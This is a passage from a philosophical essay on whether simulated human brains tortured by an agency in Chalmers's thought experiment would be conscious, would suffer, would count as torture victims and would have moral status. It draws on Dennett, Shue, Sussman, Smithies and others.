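| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness, however accurate the model | Could be conscious, if the physical wiring resembles a brain's |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the hardware is also in some sense alive |
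| Experience as activity of neural tissue (Mogensen's example) | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Godfrey-Smith's view of brain rhythms | Very probably not conscious | Possible, if the hardware has real rhythms of the right kind |
| Summers and Arvan's panpsychist doubt | No experience, or an incoherent jumble | Uncertain, and perhaps only a literal brain would do |

*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical reply, notes that Seth leaves room for consciousness in artificial systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". Some laboratories already connect living neurons to computers. A sim that ran on enough living neurons would meet the requirements of most of the views in the table, but the agency would then be growing a brain and could hardly claim that its victim was only a program.

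According to integrated information theory, the agency's choice of hardware could determine whether anyone gets hurt. The same program could run on an ordinary computer and on a brainlike machine, and the sim would plead in the same words on both, but only the one on the brainlike machine would feel anything. The interrogators could not tell from the transcripts which sim was conscious. An agency that believed the theory would have a reason to buy ordinary chips, but Chalmers thinks a sim running on those chips would be conscious.

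## Would a conscious simulated human suffer, and would it be torture?

Even if the agency chooses hardware on which the sim is conscious, the sim might not suffer under torture. People spend much of the day in conscious states that feel neither good nor bad, such as looking at a building or thinking about a meeting. A philosophical Vulcan is a conscious being that spends its whole life in such states. In *Reality+* Chalmers says he knows of no human who is like this, though he mentions reports of people who never feel pain, fear or anxiety but still have good feelings. So suffering requires something more than consciousness, and the sim would suffer only if the agency's simulation included it.

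### Pain that people do not mind

Pain has a sensory side and an emotional side. The sensory side includes where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it stabs or throbs. The emotional side makes it unpleasant and makes people want it to stop. In *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, Gerrans (2024) describes two pathways for signals from injured tissue. One goes to the part of the cortex that maps the body, and the other to regions involved in emotion. Both reach the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. According to the review *Pain Perception and Modulation*, the back of the insula registers a pain's intensity and location and passes signals to the front, which handles the emotional side.

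People with pain asymbolia feel pain without minding it. In 1928 the doctors Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with the condition who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but barely reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. Schilder had described eleven cases by 1930, according to the German article *Pain asymbolia*, but doctors have reported only about 30 in all, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Six of those patients, described in a 1988 study by Berthier and colleagues, didn't pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Five of them also ignored verbal threats.

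Researchers disagree about what these patients have lost. Some think they still sense the injury but no longer respond to it emotionally. The philosopher Colin Klein thinks they have lost the sense that the pain is their own. Gerrans quotes a similar report from someone with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. The person said that a pain felt like somebody else's. Gerrans tries to reconcile the two views. He thinks the brain models the self as the thing that gets hurt and needs looking after, and that damage to different levels of this model causes different losses.

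The evidence about where this happens in the brain is weak. Berthier's patients often had damage beyond the insula. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula on both sides and was still emotionally aware of pain. When it was published, nobody had replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia.

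People outside these rare cases can also feel pain without minding it. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) notes that people who take morphine after a pain has started commonly say the pain is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them. Lobotomised patients say the same. Their reflexes survive and, Gerrans reports, are often exaggerated, so a person can flinch violently from a pain that doesn't trouble them. A sim might do the same, so an interrogator who saw it jerk its hand away could not conclude that it was suffering.

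People can just as easily miss suffering that is there. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. The patients lay still but afterwards complained of having felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children, until one doctor had himself paralysed in an experiment and confirmed what they said. Suffering is bad while it lasts, whether or not anyone can report it later. Dennett imagines giving the patients a second drug that later erases all memory of the operation. No one would complain any more, but most people still wouldn't accept the mixture as a substitute for an anaesthetic.

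### What would the simulation have to include?

If Chalmers's replacement argument works, a fully functioning simulated brain has whatever it needs to feel agony and dread. But a reader might have some other reason for accepting that sims are conscious. Real emulations would also leave things out, as the fruit-fly model leaves out most of the slower chemical signals.

Nerve signals from an injury are the easiest part to reproduce. The agency doesn't need to simulate a burning hand, because it can give the sim's neurons the signals a burning hand would send. Dennett points out that stimulating a nerve fibre anywhere along its length normally causes pain that seems to come from the fibre's end. Amputees can feel pain in a missing limb for much the same reason.

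The signals are not enough by themselves, because the brain has to interpret them. Dennett describes soldiers who often showed no discomfort from serious wounds while waiting for treatment in the safety of a field hospital, but then complained bitterly when someone took a blood sample clumsily. A torture victim is in the opposite situation, since everything around him indicates that the injury is deliberate and that more will follow.

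The simulation also needs the chemistry that affects how much an injury hurts, including stress hormones and the brain's own opioids. Without it, a simulated person might feel pain but not be distressed by it. Or they might suffer more than a living person would, if the programmers included the circuits for distress but left out the chemicals that calm them.

It is harder to say whether a sim needs a body to suffer. Gerrans treats pain as part of how the brain regulates the body, which fits Seth's view of emotions and moods. Seth meant his argument to rule out every kind of experience in a sim. One could instead draw the narrower conclusion that sims might see and hear but never feel anything good or bad, because a simulated body can't really be harmed. This is probably the most serious way to accept step 1 of the argument and reject step 2.

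Phantom pain counts against this view to some extent, because the amputee suffers over a hand that no longer exists. The pain depends on the brain's picture of the body, which can be wrong. According to Dennett, children who lose a limb before they have learned to use it rarely get phantom sensations, so the brain seems to need a body at some point to acquire that picture. An emulation of an adult's brain would inherit the picture. A defender of the narrower conclusion can correctly reply that every amputee still has a living body to maintain. But on that view, the sim would see its hand burning, believe it was in agony and beg the interrogators to stop, yet feel nothing bad. Joe, the man whose experience fades as chips replace his neurons, is in the same predicament, so anyone who finds his case hard to believe should find the sim's hard to believe too.

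Torture also depends on fear of what comes next. To feel that fear, the sim has to remember the last session and expect another. The asymbolic patients who ignored threats seem to have lost this kind of fear, and Gerrans says that lobotomised patients are untroubled by pain or the prospect of it. A complete simulation of a normal human brain would have this fear.

The agency can't easily spare its victims by leaving out the emotional side of pain. It wants to know how ordinary people react to torture, and they react as they do largely because they can't bear it. If the programmers gave the sim simulated morphine, it would calmly report severe pain and have little reason to give in, so the agency would learn only how people on morphine react.

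### Dennett on the concept of pain

Dennett offers a quite different reason for thinking that sims can't be in pain. In an essay first published as *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), he argues that the ordinary concept of pain contradicts itself. Most people would accept both of these claims:

1. If you believe you are in pain, then you are in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

If both claims are true, anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. But people on morphine believe they are in severe pain without undergoing anything awful, so at least one of the claims is false. Someone could defend both claims by insisting that these patients don't really believe what they say. Dennett calls this "heroic" because it means that people can't reliably tell what they themselves believe.

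Ordinary speech is inconsistent in other ways too. People say that a drug kills pain, which implies the pain has gone, and also that a drug makes them insensible to pain, which implies it is still there. Dennett concludes that no theory can be consistent with everything we take for granted about pain, and that there is therefore no true theory of pain for a computer to satisfy.

This reasoning might help the agency's case, but it would also show that no human has ever been in pain, a conclusion Dennett calls "outrageous". He avoids it by saying that humans are the standard cases for our concept of pain. Any adequate theory must therefore include them among the beings that can feel pain, but it need not include robots. He compares pain to Château Latour, a wine that must come from a particular place. A chemist's copy wouldn't be Château Latour, even if no expert could tell the difference.

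So the agency could say that pain belongs to humans by definition and that its sims only have an excellent imitation. Dennett doesn't think origins settle the matter. He recommends giving up the inconsistent concept of pain and letting brain scientists find out which states normally produce its effects. Once they have a good theory, engineers could in principle build a robot that has those states. People might take a while to accept that the robot was really in pain, and in the meantime, he says, "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot". Dennett sees no reason why the states should require organic chemistry. If he is right, a sim with a complete human brain would have them.

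His puzzle also has little to do with torture, because the two claims conflict only when someone feels a pain and doesn't mind it. The agency's victim believes it is in pain and finds the pain unbearable, so this is about as clear a case of pain as there can be, even if we are unsure how to classify borderline cases.

### Simulated pain and simulated rain

Searle's remark that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet seems to apply to pain too. Dennett makes a similar point about hurricanes, saying that expecting a weather program to soak you would be like "cowering before the word 'lion'". He then imagines a program for pain. Someone types in that an anvil has fallen on a man's foot, and the computer prints that the man hops about and screams. The programmers can add lines about nerve fibres, or about a dull throb that builds to stabbing anguish, but this only makes the description longer. If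 the agency's computers did only this, there would be no victim.

Dennett contrasts programs that describe things with machines that do things, such as a robot that pushes blocks around. He admits that the line between them is blurred. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote a program whose blocks existed only inside the computer, and it is hard to say whether it moved them or described moving them.

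If the simulated human in the agency case is conscious, its pain can be real even though the electric prod is simulated. The prod is a digital object, a pattern in a computer's memory that changes the signals reaching the sim's neurons. It can't burn anyone in the interrogators' office, but even with an ordinary prod, the pain is in the experience of the person it touches. Similarly, a dreamer's terror during a nightmare is real even though the pursuer doesn't exist.

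"Simulated torture" can mean torture with simulated instruments, or it can mean a pretence of suffering, as when an actor screams on stage. Dennett mentions a robot called SIM ONE, which coughed and twitched so that medical students could practise on it. If it had groaned, the groaning would have been a pretence of suffering. A conscious sim would actually feel agony, even though the instruments were simulated.

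Simulated rain isn't real rain, but anyone who has accepted step 1 already believes that simulated consciousness is real consciousness. They would need a reason specific to pain to deny that simulated pain is real too. General arguments against conscious computers don't provide one. *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (Bishop 2009), for example, develops an argument of Hilary Putnam's against the idea that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. If the argument succeeds, it rules out all of the sim's conscious experience, including seeing and hearing.

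### The legal definition of torture

A sim could suffer terribly without being a victim of torture in the legal sense. The standard definition is in Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). CTI's *UN Convention against Torture*, an explainer for governments, divides the definition into four elements: severe pain or suffering, intention, a purpose, and the involvement of a public official. The Convention also specifies that the victim is "a person".

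The pain or suffering can be physical or mental, so it doesn't matter that the sim has no flesh to injure. If steps 1 and 2 are right, the agency can make the suffering as severe as it wants.

The staff also act intentionally, because they put the sim through torture to see what torture does. An interrogator who sincerely believed that the sim felt nothing might deny that he intended any pain, but someone who accepts that the sim is conscious and suffers can't use that defence.

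The agency's purpose is a little unusual, because torturers typically want the victim to tell them something, and this agency wants to watch the victim react. But its staff are still obtaining information from the victim, and Article 1 of the Convention lists obtaining "information or a confession" from the victim or a third person. The Convention also introduces that list with the words "such purposes as", so the listed purposes are only examples. If the agency had copied the sim from a real prisoner to learn the prisoner's secrets, the purpose would fit exactly.

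The staff of an intelligence agency are public officials. A private company that did the same thing would fall outside the definition unless officials had asked for it or allowed it.

The remaining requirement is that the victim be "a person". The preamble to the Convention refers to "all members of the human family" and the dignity of "the human person", and the drafters presumably weren't thinking about software. A court today would probably treat a sim as somebody's property. People do talk about torturing dogs, but the law treats that as animal cruelty.

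The philosophical sense of "person" is wider. John Locke used the word for a thinking being that can reason and consider itself as the same being at different times. A sim with a working human brain would meet that description, and one copied from an adult would remember a childhood. Many legal systems once denied that enslaved people were persons. Owners still tortured them, and the law was wrong to deny their personhood. If the sim is a person in Locke's sense, "torture" is the right word for what the agency does, even if no court could convict anyone of it.

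### Defencelessness and self-betrayal

Philosophers have argued that torture is wrong for reasons beyond the pain it causes. In his essay *Torture* (1978), Henry Shue asks why many people accept killing in war but not torture, although death seems the greater harm. He answers that a soldier in combat can fight back, whereas a torturer attacks someone who has already lost the fight and can't defend himself. Shue considers the reply that a prisoner under interrogation can still end the torture by saying what he knows. He doubts that this is much of a defence, because an innocent prisoner has nothing to reveal and the torturer can't tell when a guilty one has revealed everything.

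The sim is at least as defenceless as Shue's prisoner. It cannot reach its captors, who exist outside its world. And since the agency wants reactions, not secrets, nothing the sim could say would satisfy the interrogators. Shue contrasts interrogation with torture meant to terrorise other people, where the victim's cooperation is irrelevant. The agency calls its work research on interrogation, but in this respect its victims are more like victims of the second kind.

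David Sussman, in *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2005), thinks Shue's account leaves something out. Besides hurting a helpless person, the torturer uses the victim's own body and feelings against him. The pain and the urge to give in are both the victim's own, so he feels that he is helping to break himself. Sussman thinks this forced self-betrayal makes torture different from other kinds of cruelty.

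To be wronged in this way, a victim needs commitments of its own and feelings that can be turned against those commitments. A mouse probably lacks the commitments, and a patient with asymbolia may lack the feelings, especially if Klein is right that the pain doesn't seem to be theirs. A sim with a normal human brain would have both. The agency might object that it wrote the sim's loyalties, so the sim has nothing of its own to betray. This objection fails if the sim is a copy of a real adult, whose loyalties formed over that person's life. It isn't very convincing for other sims either, because people have convictions of their own even though nobody chooses their upbringing.

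The agency could also edit the sim's brain, without inflicting pain, until the sim cooperated. On Sussman's account this might not be torture, because the agency would not have made the victim work against himself. It might still come close to what American law forbids. Luban and Newell (2019) argue in *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture* that the CIA's treatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was torture under a clause in the US Torture Act about mind-altering procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". The CIA had decades of research on how to make prisoners physically weak, intensely afraid and "helplessly dependent". An agency could produce all three conditions in a sim by changing numbers in the simulation.

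### The power of the makers

A sim is dependent from the moment someone starts the program. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if

1. B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish,
2. B can get it only from A, and
3. A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski makes this a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if several independent people can supply what B needs, if the need is less important, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. The agency's victim is almost as vulnerable as possible on all three counts. It needs the pain to stop, only the agency can stop it, and Chalmers describes nothing that restrains the agency.

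A human prisoner in a secret cell is also badly off by this measure, but his captors didn't make his body and don't fully control it. He may faint or die, and somebody outside may be looking for him. Chomanski quotes Sandberg as observing that anyone with access to the computer can erase or change a sim's mental states, or copy the sim without its noticing. With that access, the agency could prevent its victim from ever losing consciousness.

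Chomanski also quotes Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who wrote in 2015 that the person running a simulated world could have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants. That person could cause disasters, bring back the dead, adjust a sim's psychology directly or return to an earlier save point. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that whoever has these powers also has "the obligations of a god".

Dependence is not always bad. Airline passengers depend on the pilot for their lives, and friends make themselves vulnerable to each other. Chomanski answers that these people choose their dependence, that it usually ends, and that friends don't normally need each other to stay alive. A sim could not have consented to being created. It is more like a very small child, except that it may have an adult's mind and remain dependent for as long as it exists.

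Even so, Chomanski doesn't think this vulnerability always makes it wrong to create a sim. He thinks it depends on whether the people in charge can be expected to exploit the vulnerability, and he discusses institutions that might stop them. The agency creates its sims in order to exploit them. Parents owe their child more protection than strangers do, partly because they caused the child to need it. The agency is responsible for its sim's needs in the same way, but it tortures the sim instead of protecting it.

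## Why does the verdict depend on the victims' mental life?

The agency owes its sim protection only if the sim has something to lose. We say that a car needs oil, but a driver who lets the oil run out does the car no wrong. Chalmers thinks an unconscious sim would be like the car, for reasons he gives in *Reality+* shortly after the agency case. Set out in steps, they are:

1. A being has moral status only if some things can be good or bad for it.
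2. If a being has no capacity for experience, nothing can be good or bad for it from its own perspective.
3. So a being with no capacity for experience has no moral status.

If this is right, torturing an unconscious sim leaves nobody worse off, because the sim has no welfare to count.

Chalmers ties moral status to the capacity for consciousness, and denies it only to things that cannot be conscious and never will be. A patient under a general anaesthetic may be experiencing nothing, but she keeps her moral status because she can wake up. The same is true of a conscious sim that the agency has paused for the night.

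The phrase "from its own perspective" matters even more. A drought is bad for a tree because it makes the tree wither, and some environmentalists think we should care about that for the tree's sake. For the conclusion to follow, the first step has to mean that only what is good or bad from a being's own perspective gives it moral status, and a defender of trees will deny that. Chalmers makes some room for this objection in *Sentience and Moral Status*, a later paper that expands on the chapter. He allows that trees and zombies might have a partial sort of welfare, though nothing would be good or bad from their own perspective.

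### One human and five zombies

Chalmers tests the principle with what he calls the zombie trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for one conscious human, and you can switch it to another track, where it will kill five philosophical zombies, who are like us but have no experiences. It doesn't matter whether the zombies would be useful to anyone. In his informal polls, most people have said you should switch tracks and kill the zombies. A small minority think a zombie counts for as much as a human, so they would let the trolley hit the human.

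One can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from the majority's answer. The weak conclusion is that conscious creatures matter more morally than nonconscious ones. The strong conclusion is that nonconscious creatures don't matter at all for their own sake, so there is never a moral reason to spare one.

Some arithmetic shows how little the majority's answer does to support the strong conclusion. Suppose we can add lives up, counting a human life as 1 and a zombie's life as *z*. Killing the five zombies is then better than killing the human whenever

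$$5z < 1$$

so *z* only has to be less than a fifth. Someone who thinks a zombie matters a tenth as much as a human should also switch tracks. But the agency needs the strong conclusion if it wants to treat its unconscious sims as mere objects. If each sim counted for even a tenth of a person, an agency that used thousands of them would have a lot to answer for.

Chalmers also asks whether you should kill one conscious chicken or a planet of humanoid zombies. Suppose the chicken counts for a hundredth of a human and the planet has eight billion inhabitants. Saving the chicken then makes sense only if *z* is below about one trillionth, which amounts to the strong conclusion. People disagree much more about this choice, and in *Reality+* Chalmers says his own intuition wavers.

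In the later paper, Chalmers says he would in practice kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies felt nothing. He is inclined to think that zombies don't matter, but he isn't sure enough to risk a moral disaster on that scale. If there were one chance in a thousand that each zombie mattered as much as a chicken, it would be reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of one chicken. Zombies may also have intelligence, rationality and goals, which he thinks arguably count for something even without consciousness. So even if nobody doubted that the agency's sims were unconscious, Chalmers would have a reason to say only that torturing them is "perhaps" acceptable.

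Chalmers is surer about a choice between one human and one zombie. Anyone who is indifferent between them must think consciousness adds nothing to the human's importance, and he strongly disagrees.

Chalmers's argument relies on intuitions, so it matters whether other people share them. Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025) write in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* that scientists, philosophers and laypeople widely regard consciousness and the ability to feel emotions as key to moral status. In *Minds Matter: The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) examine whether the public shares the common assumption that consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status, using data from a main survey of 1,143 people and a follow-up with 350.

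Another method is to describe a creature's behaviour and ask people whether to let it die. The experiments in *Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* separately tested signs of visual awareness, of the capacity for states such as suffering, of self-awareness and of unified experience. Testing them separately is useful because Singer thinks only the signs of suffering or enjoyment should matter, and Chalmers disagrees. But people in such experiments infer consciousness from behaviour, and a zombie sim behaves just like a conscious one, so their answers can't show what they would think about a sim that begged for mercy but felt nothing.

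### Can they suffer, or are they conscious?

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the important question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer says in *Animal Liberation* that a being that can't suffer or enjoy things has no interests at all. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls this "narrow sentientism" and contrasts it with "broad sentientism", on which any capacity for felt experience is enough. Chalmers takes a broad view in *Reality+*, where he says he thinks Bentham should have asked whether animals are conscious.

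We can't use the agency case to decide between Singer and Chalmers, because their verdicts on it agree. Both condemn the torture if the sims are conscious, since the sims are then also in agony, and both see no victim if the sims feel nothing. To tell the two views apart, we need a creature that is conscious but can't suffer.

This is why Chalmers invented the philosophical Vulcan. A Vulcan sees, hears and has complex thoughts, and it may want to advance science, help those around it or raise a family. But it feels no pleasure when it succeeds or disappointment when it fails.

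In Chalmers's Vulcan trolley problem, the choice is between one ordinary human and five Vulcans, and he thinks you should not kill the Vulcans. He would not kill a planet of them to save one human either. He says it would be "monstrous" to kill one Vulcan to get to work an hour earlier, and he thinks it would be just as monstrous if the Vulcan didn't care whether it lived or died. Chalmers is glad not to be a Vulcan, because feelings make his life better, but he thinks a Vulcan matters about as much as he does.

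Chalmers supports this intuition with an argument about people who feel only very faint pleasures and pains. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make so much difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then unemotional people matter less than emotional ones, which he finds monstrous too.

I think Singer's side has a fair answer.

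Any view that draws a line between creatures that have moral status and creatures that don't will have nearly identical creatures on either side of it. Chalmers's line separates a very dimly conscious creature from a zombie. He can make the jump smaller by letting moral status grow with the richness of consciousness, as he does for ants, but then he has to say whether people with less rich inner lives matter less.

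Something other than consciousness might also explain the intuition about Vulcans. In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, interviewer Robert Wiblin suggests that we can't really picture a Vulcan, so we give it feelings without noticing. He adds that a habit of killing agents is dangerous, since they may fight back and violence may spread. His colleague Arden Koehler points out that all this applies to zombies too, yet she is much more reluctant to sacrifice Vulcans than zombies. Wiblin answers that people may picture zombies as objects and Vulcans as agents. When he imagines a computer that consciously sees and hears but never does anything, he no longer thinks it wrong to switch it off. Chalmers partly agrees, and suggests that conscious thought gives a being far more moral status than bare sensation does.

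*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post prompted by one of Chalmers's talks, takes a position between the two. It separates whether Vulcans matter from whether their lives contain anything good or bad. Their lives may contain neither, but missing out on good feelings could itself be bad for them, and we would then have strong reasons to give them feelings if we could.

The dispute between Singer and Chalmers could matter to the agency after all, because a sim might see, hear and think but never feel bad. Seth's account of emotion leaves this possibility open, since a sim has no living body to protect. Such a sim would be a Vulcan, even if it screamed. On Singer's view the agency could do anything to the sim without wronging it, while on Chalmers's view the sim would still matter about as much as a human being. Chalmers similarly worries that AI systems might become conscious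 before they can feel pleasure or pain.

### Why would welfare need feelings?

Smithies gives the fullest defence of the Bentham and Singer side in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He finds the Vulcan cases intuitively compelling but thinks they conflate two ways of mattering morally. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to shorten a drive to work, although neither has any welfare. They matter because of what they do for beings that have welfare, and Vulcans and zombies could matter in the same way. Smithies thinks this also explains why Chalmers hesitates to sacrifice a planet of zombies for a chicken.

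Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that the Vulcan's death will affect nobody else. Killing it still seems to him about as bad as killing a human, and nobody thinks destroying a painting is that bad. The reply shows that Smithies's distinction doesn't explain away Chalmers's intuition, but it won't persuade someone who lacks the intuition.

Smithies and Chalmers agree that zombies have no welfare, but both deny that welfare depends only on experience. They accept Robert Nozick's example of the experience machine, which gives its user the experience of a wonderful life while nothing the user believes about that life is true. Most people think the user is missing something. Smithies therefore asks why zombies have no welfare. If friendship and achievement are good for us beyond how they feel, why couldn't a zombie have them?

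Smithies's answer starts from an idea of the philosopher Peter Railton's, that nothing can be good for you if it would leave you completely cold. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. Desires give reasons to act only by disposing their owner to feel pleasure in what they are about.
3. So a being has welfare only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure.

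This would explain why zombies have no welfare, but it excludes Vulcans for the same reason.

Smithies supports the second step, the controversial one, with Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. Smithies thinks the man has no reason to do it, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio playing. Vulcans, in Smithies's view, pursue science the way this man turns on radios.

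Chalmers thinks the comparison is unfair, because a Vulcan scientist believes that science is important and can say why. Smithies anticipates this objection and argues that a belief that science is important needs a justification, so it can only pass on reasons that come from elsewhere, whereas pleasure in something for its own sake needs no further reason. Chalmers answers that the same argument would threaten mathematics, where some beliefs also have to be justified without resting on others. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish a brain system for wanting from one for liking, and think that each can work without the other.

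The radio example shows that a bare urge gives its owner little reason to act, but not that pleasure is what's missing. If the man felt pleasure whenever he imagined a radio playing, his habit would be easier to understand, but it would hardly be as sensible as a Vulcan's search for a cure for malaria.

Smithies has a stronger case with the Blob, an imagined creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has conscious sensations and even simple thoughts, such as "that is red", but it doesn't care about red things or its own survival. Smithies can't see how anyone could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about a simpler blob that only experiences brightness now and then, but he is more confident about creatures that think. He is attracted to the view that any consciousness brings partial moral status and that conscious thought brings full moral status. This view would give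 Smithies's Blob, which notices colours without caring about them, the same moral status as a human being. Chalmers concedes that he may need further conditions for full moral status.

Luke Roelofs defends a middle position, on which a being has moral status if it has conscious states that can motivate it. This includes Vulcans, whose conscious judgements about what is worthwhile move them to act, and excludes the Blob. Chalmers finds the position much more plausible than Singer's but still too narrow. He thinks it would be very wrong to kill a "pure thinker", a being that thinks consciously about mathematics and philosophy but has no senses, feelings or motivation to act. It is unclear whether such a being is possible, because anything that works on a proof seems to be motivated to finish it.

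For the agency's purposes, Roelofs's position has a clear advantage over Chalmers's. It explains why treatment could go well or badly from a Vulcan sim's point of view, since the sim has aims and is aware of them. When Koehler says in the 80,000 Hours interview that she wouldn't know how to avoid harming a being without feelings, Chalmers suggests that sometimes we can ask it, but asking works only if the being has preferences.

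### Desires without experience

If the verdict depends so much on the victims' aims, do those aims need to be conscious? In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a scientist who captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. The robots feel nothing, but they have plans and hopes for their own lives. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong. Uriah Kriegel replies that words in the story like "desperately" and "angry" imply feelings that the robots are not supposed to have, and that nobody can harm metal plates by rearranging them.

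Kagan's robots closely resemble the agency's unconscious sims. A fully functioning simulated brain without experience would still form plans, remember its family and try to escape. On a common theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. On this theory, the unconscious sim wants the torture to stop.

Peter Carruthers reached a similar view by imagining a man, Phenumb, who feels nothing when his desires are satisfied or thwarted. In a 1999 article he argued that Phenumb still deserves our sympathy, because the most basic mental harm is a thwarted desire, not a bad feeling. He concluded that animals could deserve sympathy even if their mental states had no felt quality. But Phenumb is conscious in other ways, so a reader can sympathise with him and still deny that a zombie's thwarted desires matter. Chalmers takes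 roughly this view. He is willing to grant that zombies have desires, and he says that desires without feelings are enough to give a conscious creature moral status. He doesn't have the same intuition about zombies, although he calls his views on them unsettled.

Others see no moral difference between a Vulcan and a zombie. In the forum discussion *Would you kill a Vulcan to save a shrimp*, one commenter would feel bad about lying to a Vulcan or trampling on its plans, and just as bad if the Vulcan were a zombie. This reaction suggests that people's sympathy for Vulcans is partly sympathy for agents in general, which is awkward for Chalmers.

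Neil Levy argued in *The Value of Consciousness* (2014) that the felt quality of experience explains less of what we value than philosophers suppose, and that much of what we value depends on what mental states do. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing*, arguing that a system could have welfare without phenomenal consciousness. They think some existing AI agents might qualify under leading theories of desire and welfare. An emulated human brain would qualify far more easily, since its goals are as complex and lasting as ours. Delon, in *Agential value*, also argues that things can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing, and that such a being would have moral status.

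One way to resist these views is to restrict which desires matter for welfare. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, ties these desires to affect, which would exclude most zombies and Vulcans. A commenter objects that this also excludes much of what we recognise as our own desires, such as a detached moral judgement that something ought to happen. The objection is a good one, but it supports counting Vulcans' desires more than zombies', because someone can accept that detached desires matter and still require the being that has them to be conscious.

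Chalmers offers a reason to insist on this. He thinks things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so consciousness makes it possible for friendship, knowledge and satisfied desires to be good for anyone. He calls this explanation speculative. Someone like Kagan will see it as a restatement of the disputed principle, since the robot mother behaves as though her child means something to her.

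### What if consciousness is an illusion?

Illusionists believe that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality that zombies supposedly lack, doesn't exist. People are convinced that they have it, but they are mistaken. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chalmers points out that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims:

1. Moral status requires consciousness.
2. Consciousness is an illusion.
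3. Some beings have moral status.

Chalmers rejects the second claim. An illusionist has to reject one of the others. Rejecting the third would mean that nothing we do to anyone matters for that person's sake, and Chalmers knows of no illusionist who has rejected it. That leaves the first claim. Chalmers considers three things that might replace consciousness as the basis of moral status: the illusion of suffering, which he finds an odd thing to care about; suffering understood as an unconscious process that affects behaviour in certain ways; and the frustration of preferences, which he thinks is probably the simplest choice.

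François Kammerer, an illusionist who is nonetheless drawn to the idea that consciousness grounds value, has worked extensively on this problem. In *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022), he argues that if the mind is wholly physical, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important morally. Our conviction that it matters comes largely from introspection, which makes experience seem unlike anything else in nature. Materialists already think this impression is misleading, so they have less reason to trust a moral conviction based on it.

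Most materialists are not illusionists, and they can answer that pain is a physical process that really hurts. It may be obvious to us that pain is bad even if we don't understand what pain is. Kammerer's challenge is strongest against people who think consciousness matters because it is radically different from everything physical.

Illusionism doesn't excuse the agency for torturing sims, because it implies that human prisoners aren't conscious either, in the sense that philosophers have in mind. Any replacement for consciousness has to explain why it is wrong to torture a human. If the replacement depends on how the brain works, as all three of Chalmers's candidates seem to, then a sim with a fully functioning simulated brain has it too.

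### Four sims in the torture chamber

The table applies these views to four sims and covers only wrongs to the sims themselves. The philosophers mostly didn't discuss such cases, so the verdicts are what their principles imply. The two zombie sims behave alike and differ only in whether we accept that their goal-directed states are real desires.

| | Singer and Smithies | Chalmers | Roelofs | Desire and agency views |
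|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zombie sim without real desires** | Neither torture nor killing wrongs it | Probably neither wrongs it | Neither wrongs it | Neither wrongs it |
| **Zombie sim with desires** | Neither wrongs it | Probably neither, but it might have partial moral status | Neither wrongs it | Both wrong it by defeating its aims |
| **Vulcan sim** | Neither wrongs it | Torture wrongs it, though not by causing pain. Killing it is about as bad as killing a human | Both wrong it, if its conscious judgements motivate it | Both wrong it by defeating its aims |
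| **Ordinary conscious sim** | Torture is a grave wrong. Killing it is wrong if its life would have been good | Both are grave wrongs | Both are grave wrongs | Both are grave wrongs |

Trolley problems are about killing, and judgments about killing may not apply to torture. The interrogators can't make a Vulcan sim suffer, but they can lock it up, damage its simulated body and keep it from everything it wants to do. On Chalmers's view, this would wrong the Vulcan, though probably much less than it would wrong a sim that was in agony. Killing the Vulcan would be worse than mistreating it in these ways, because it would end a conscious life.

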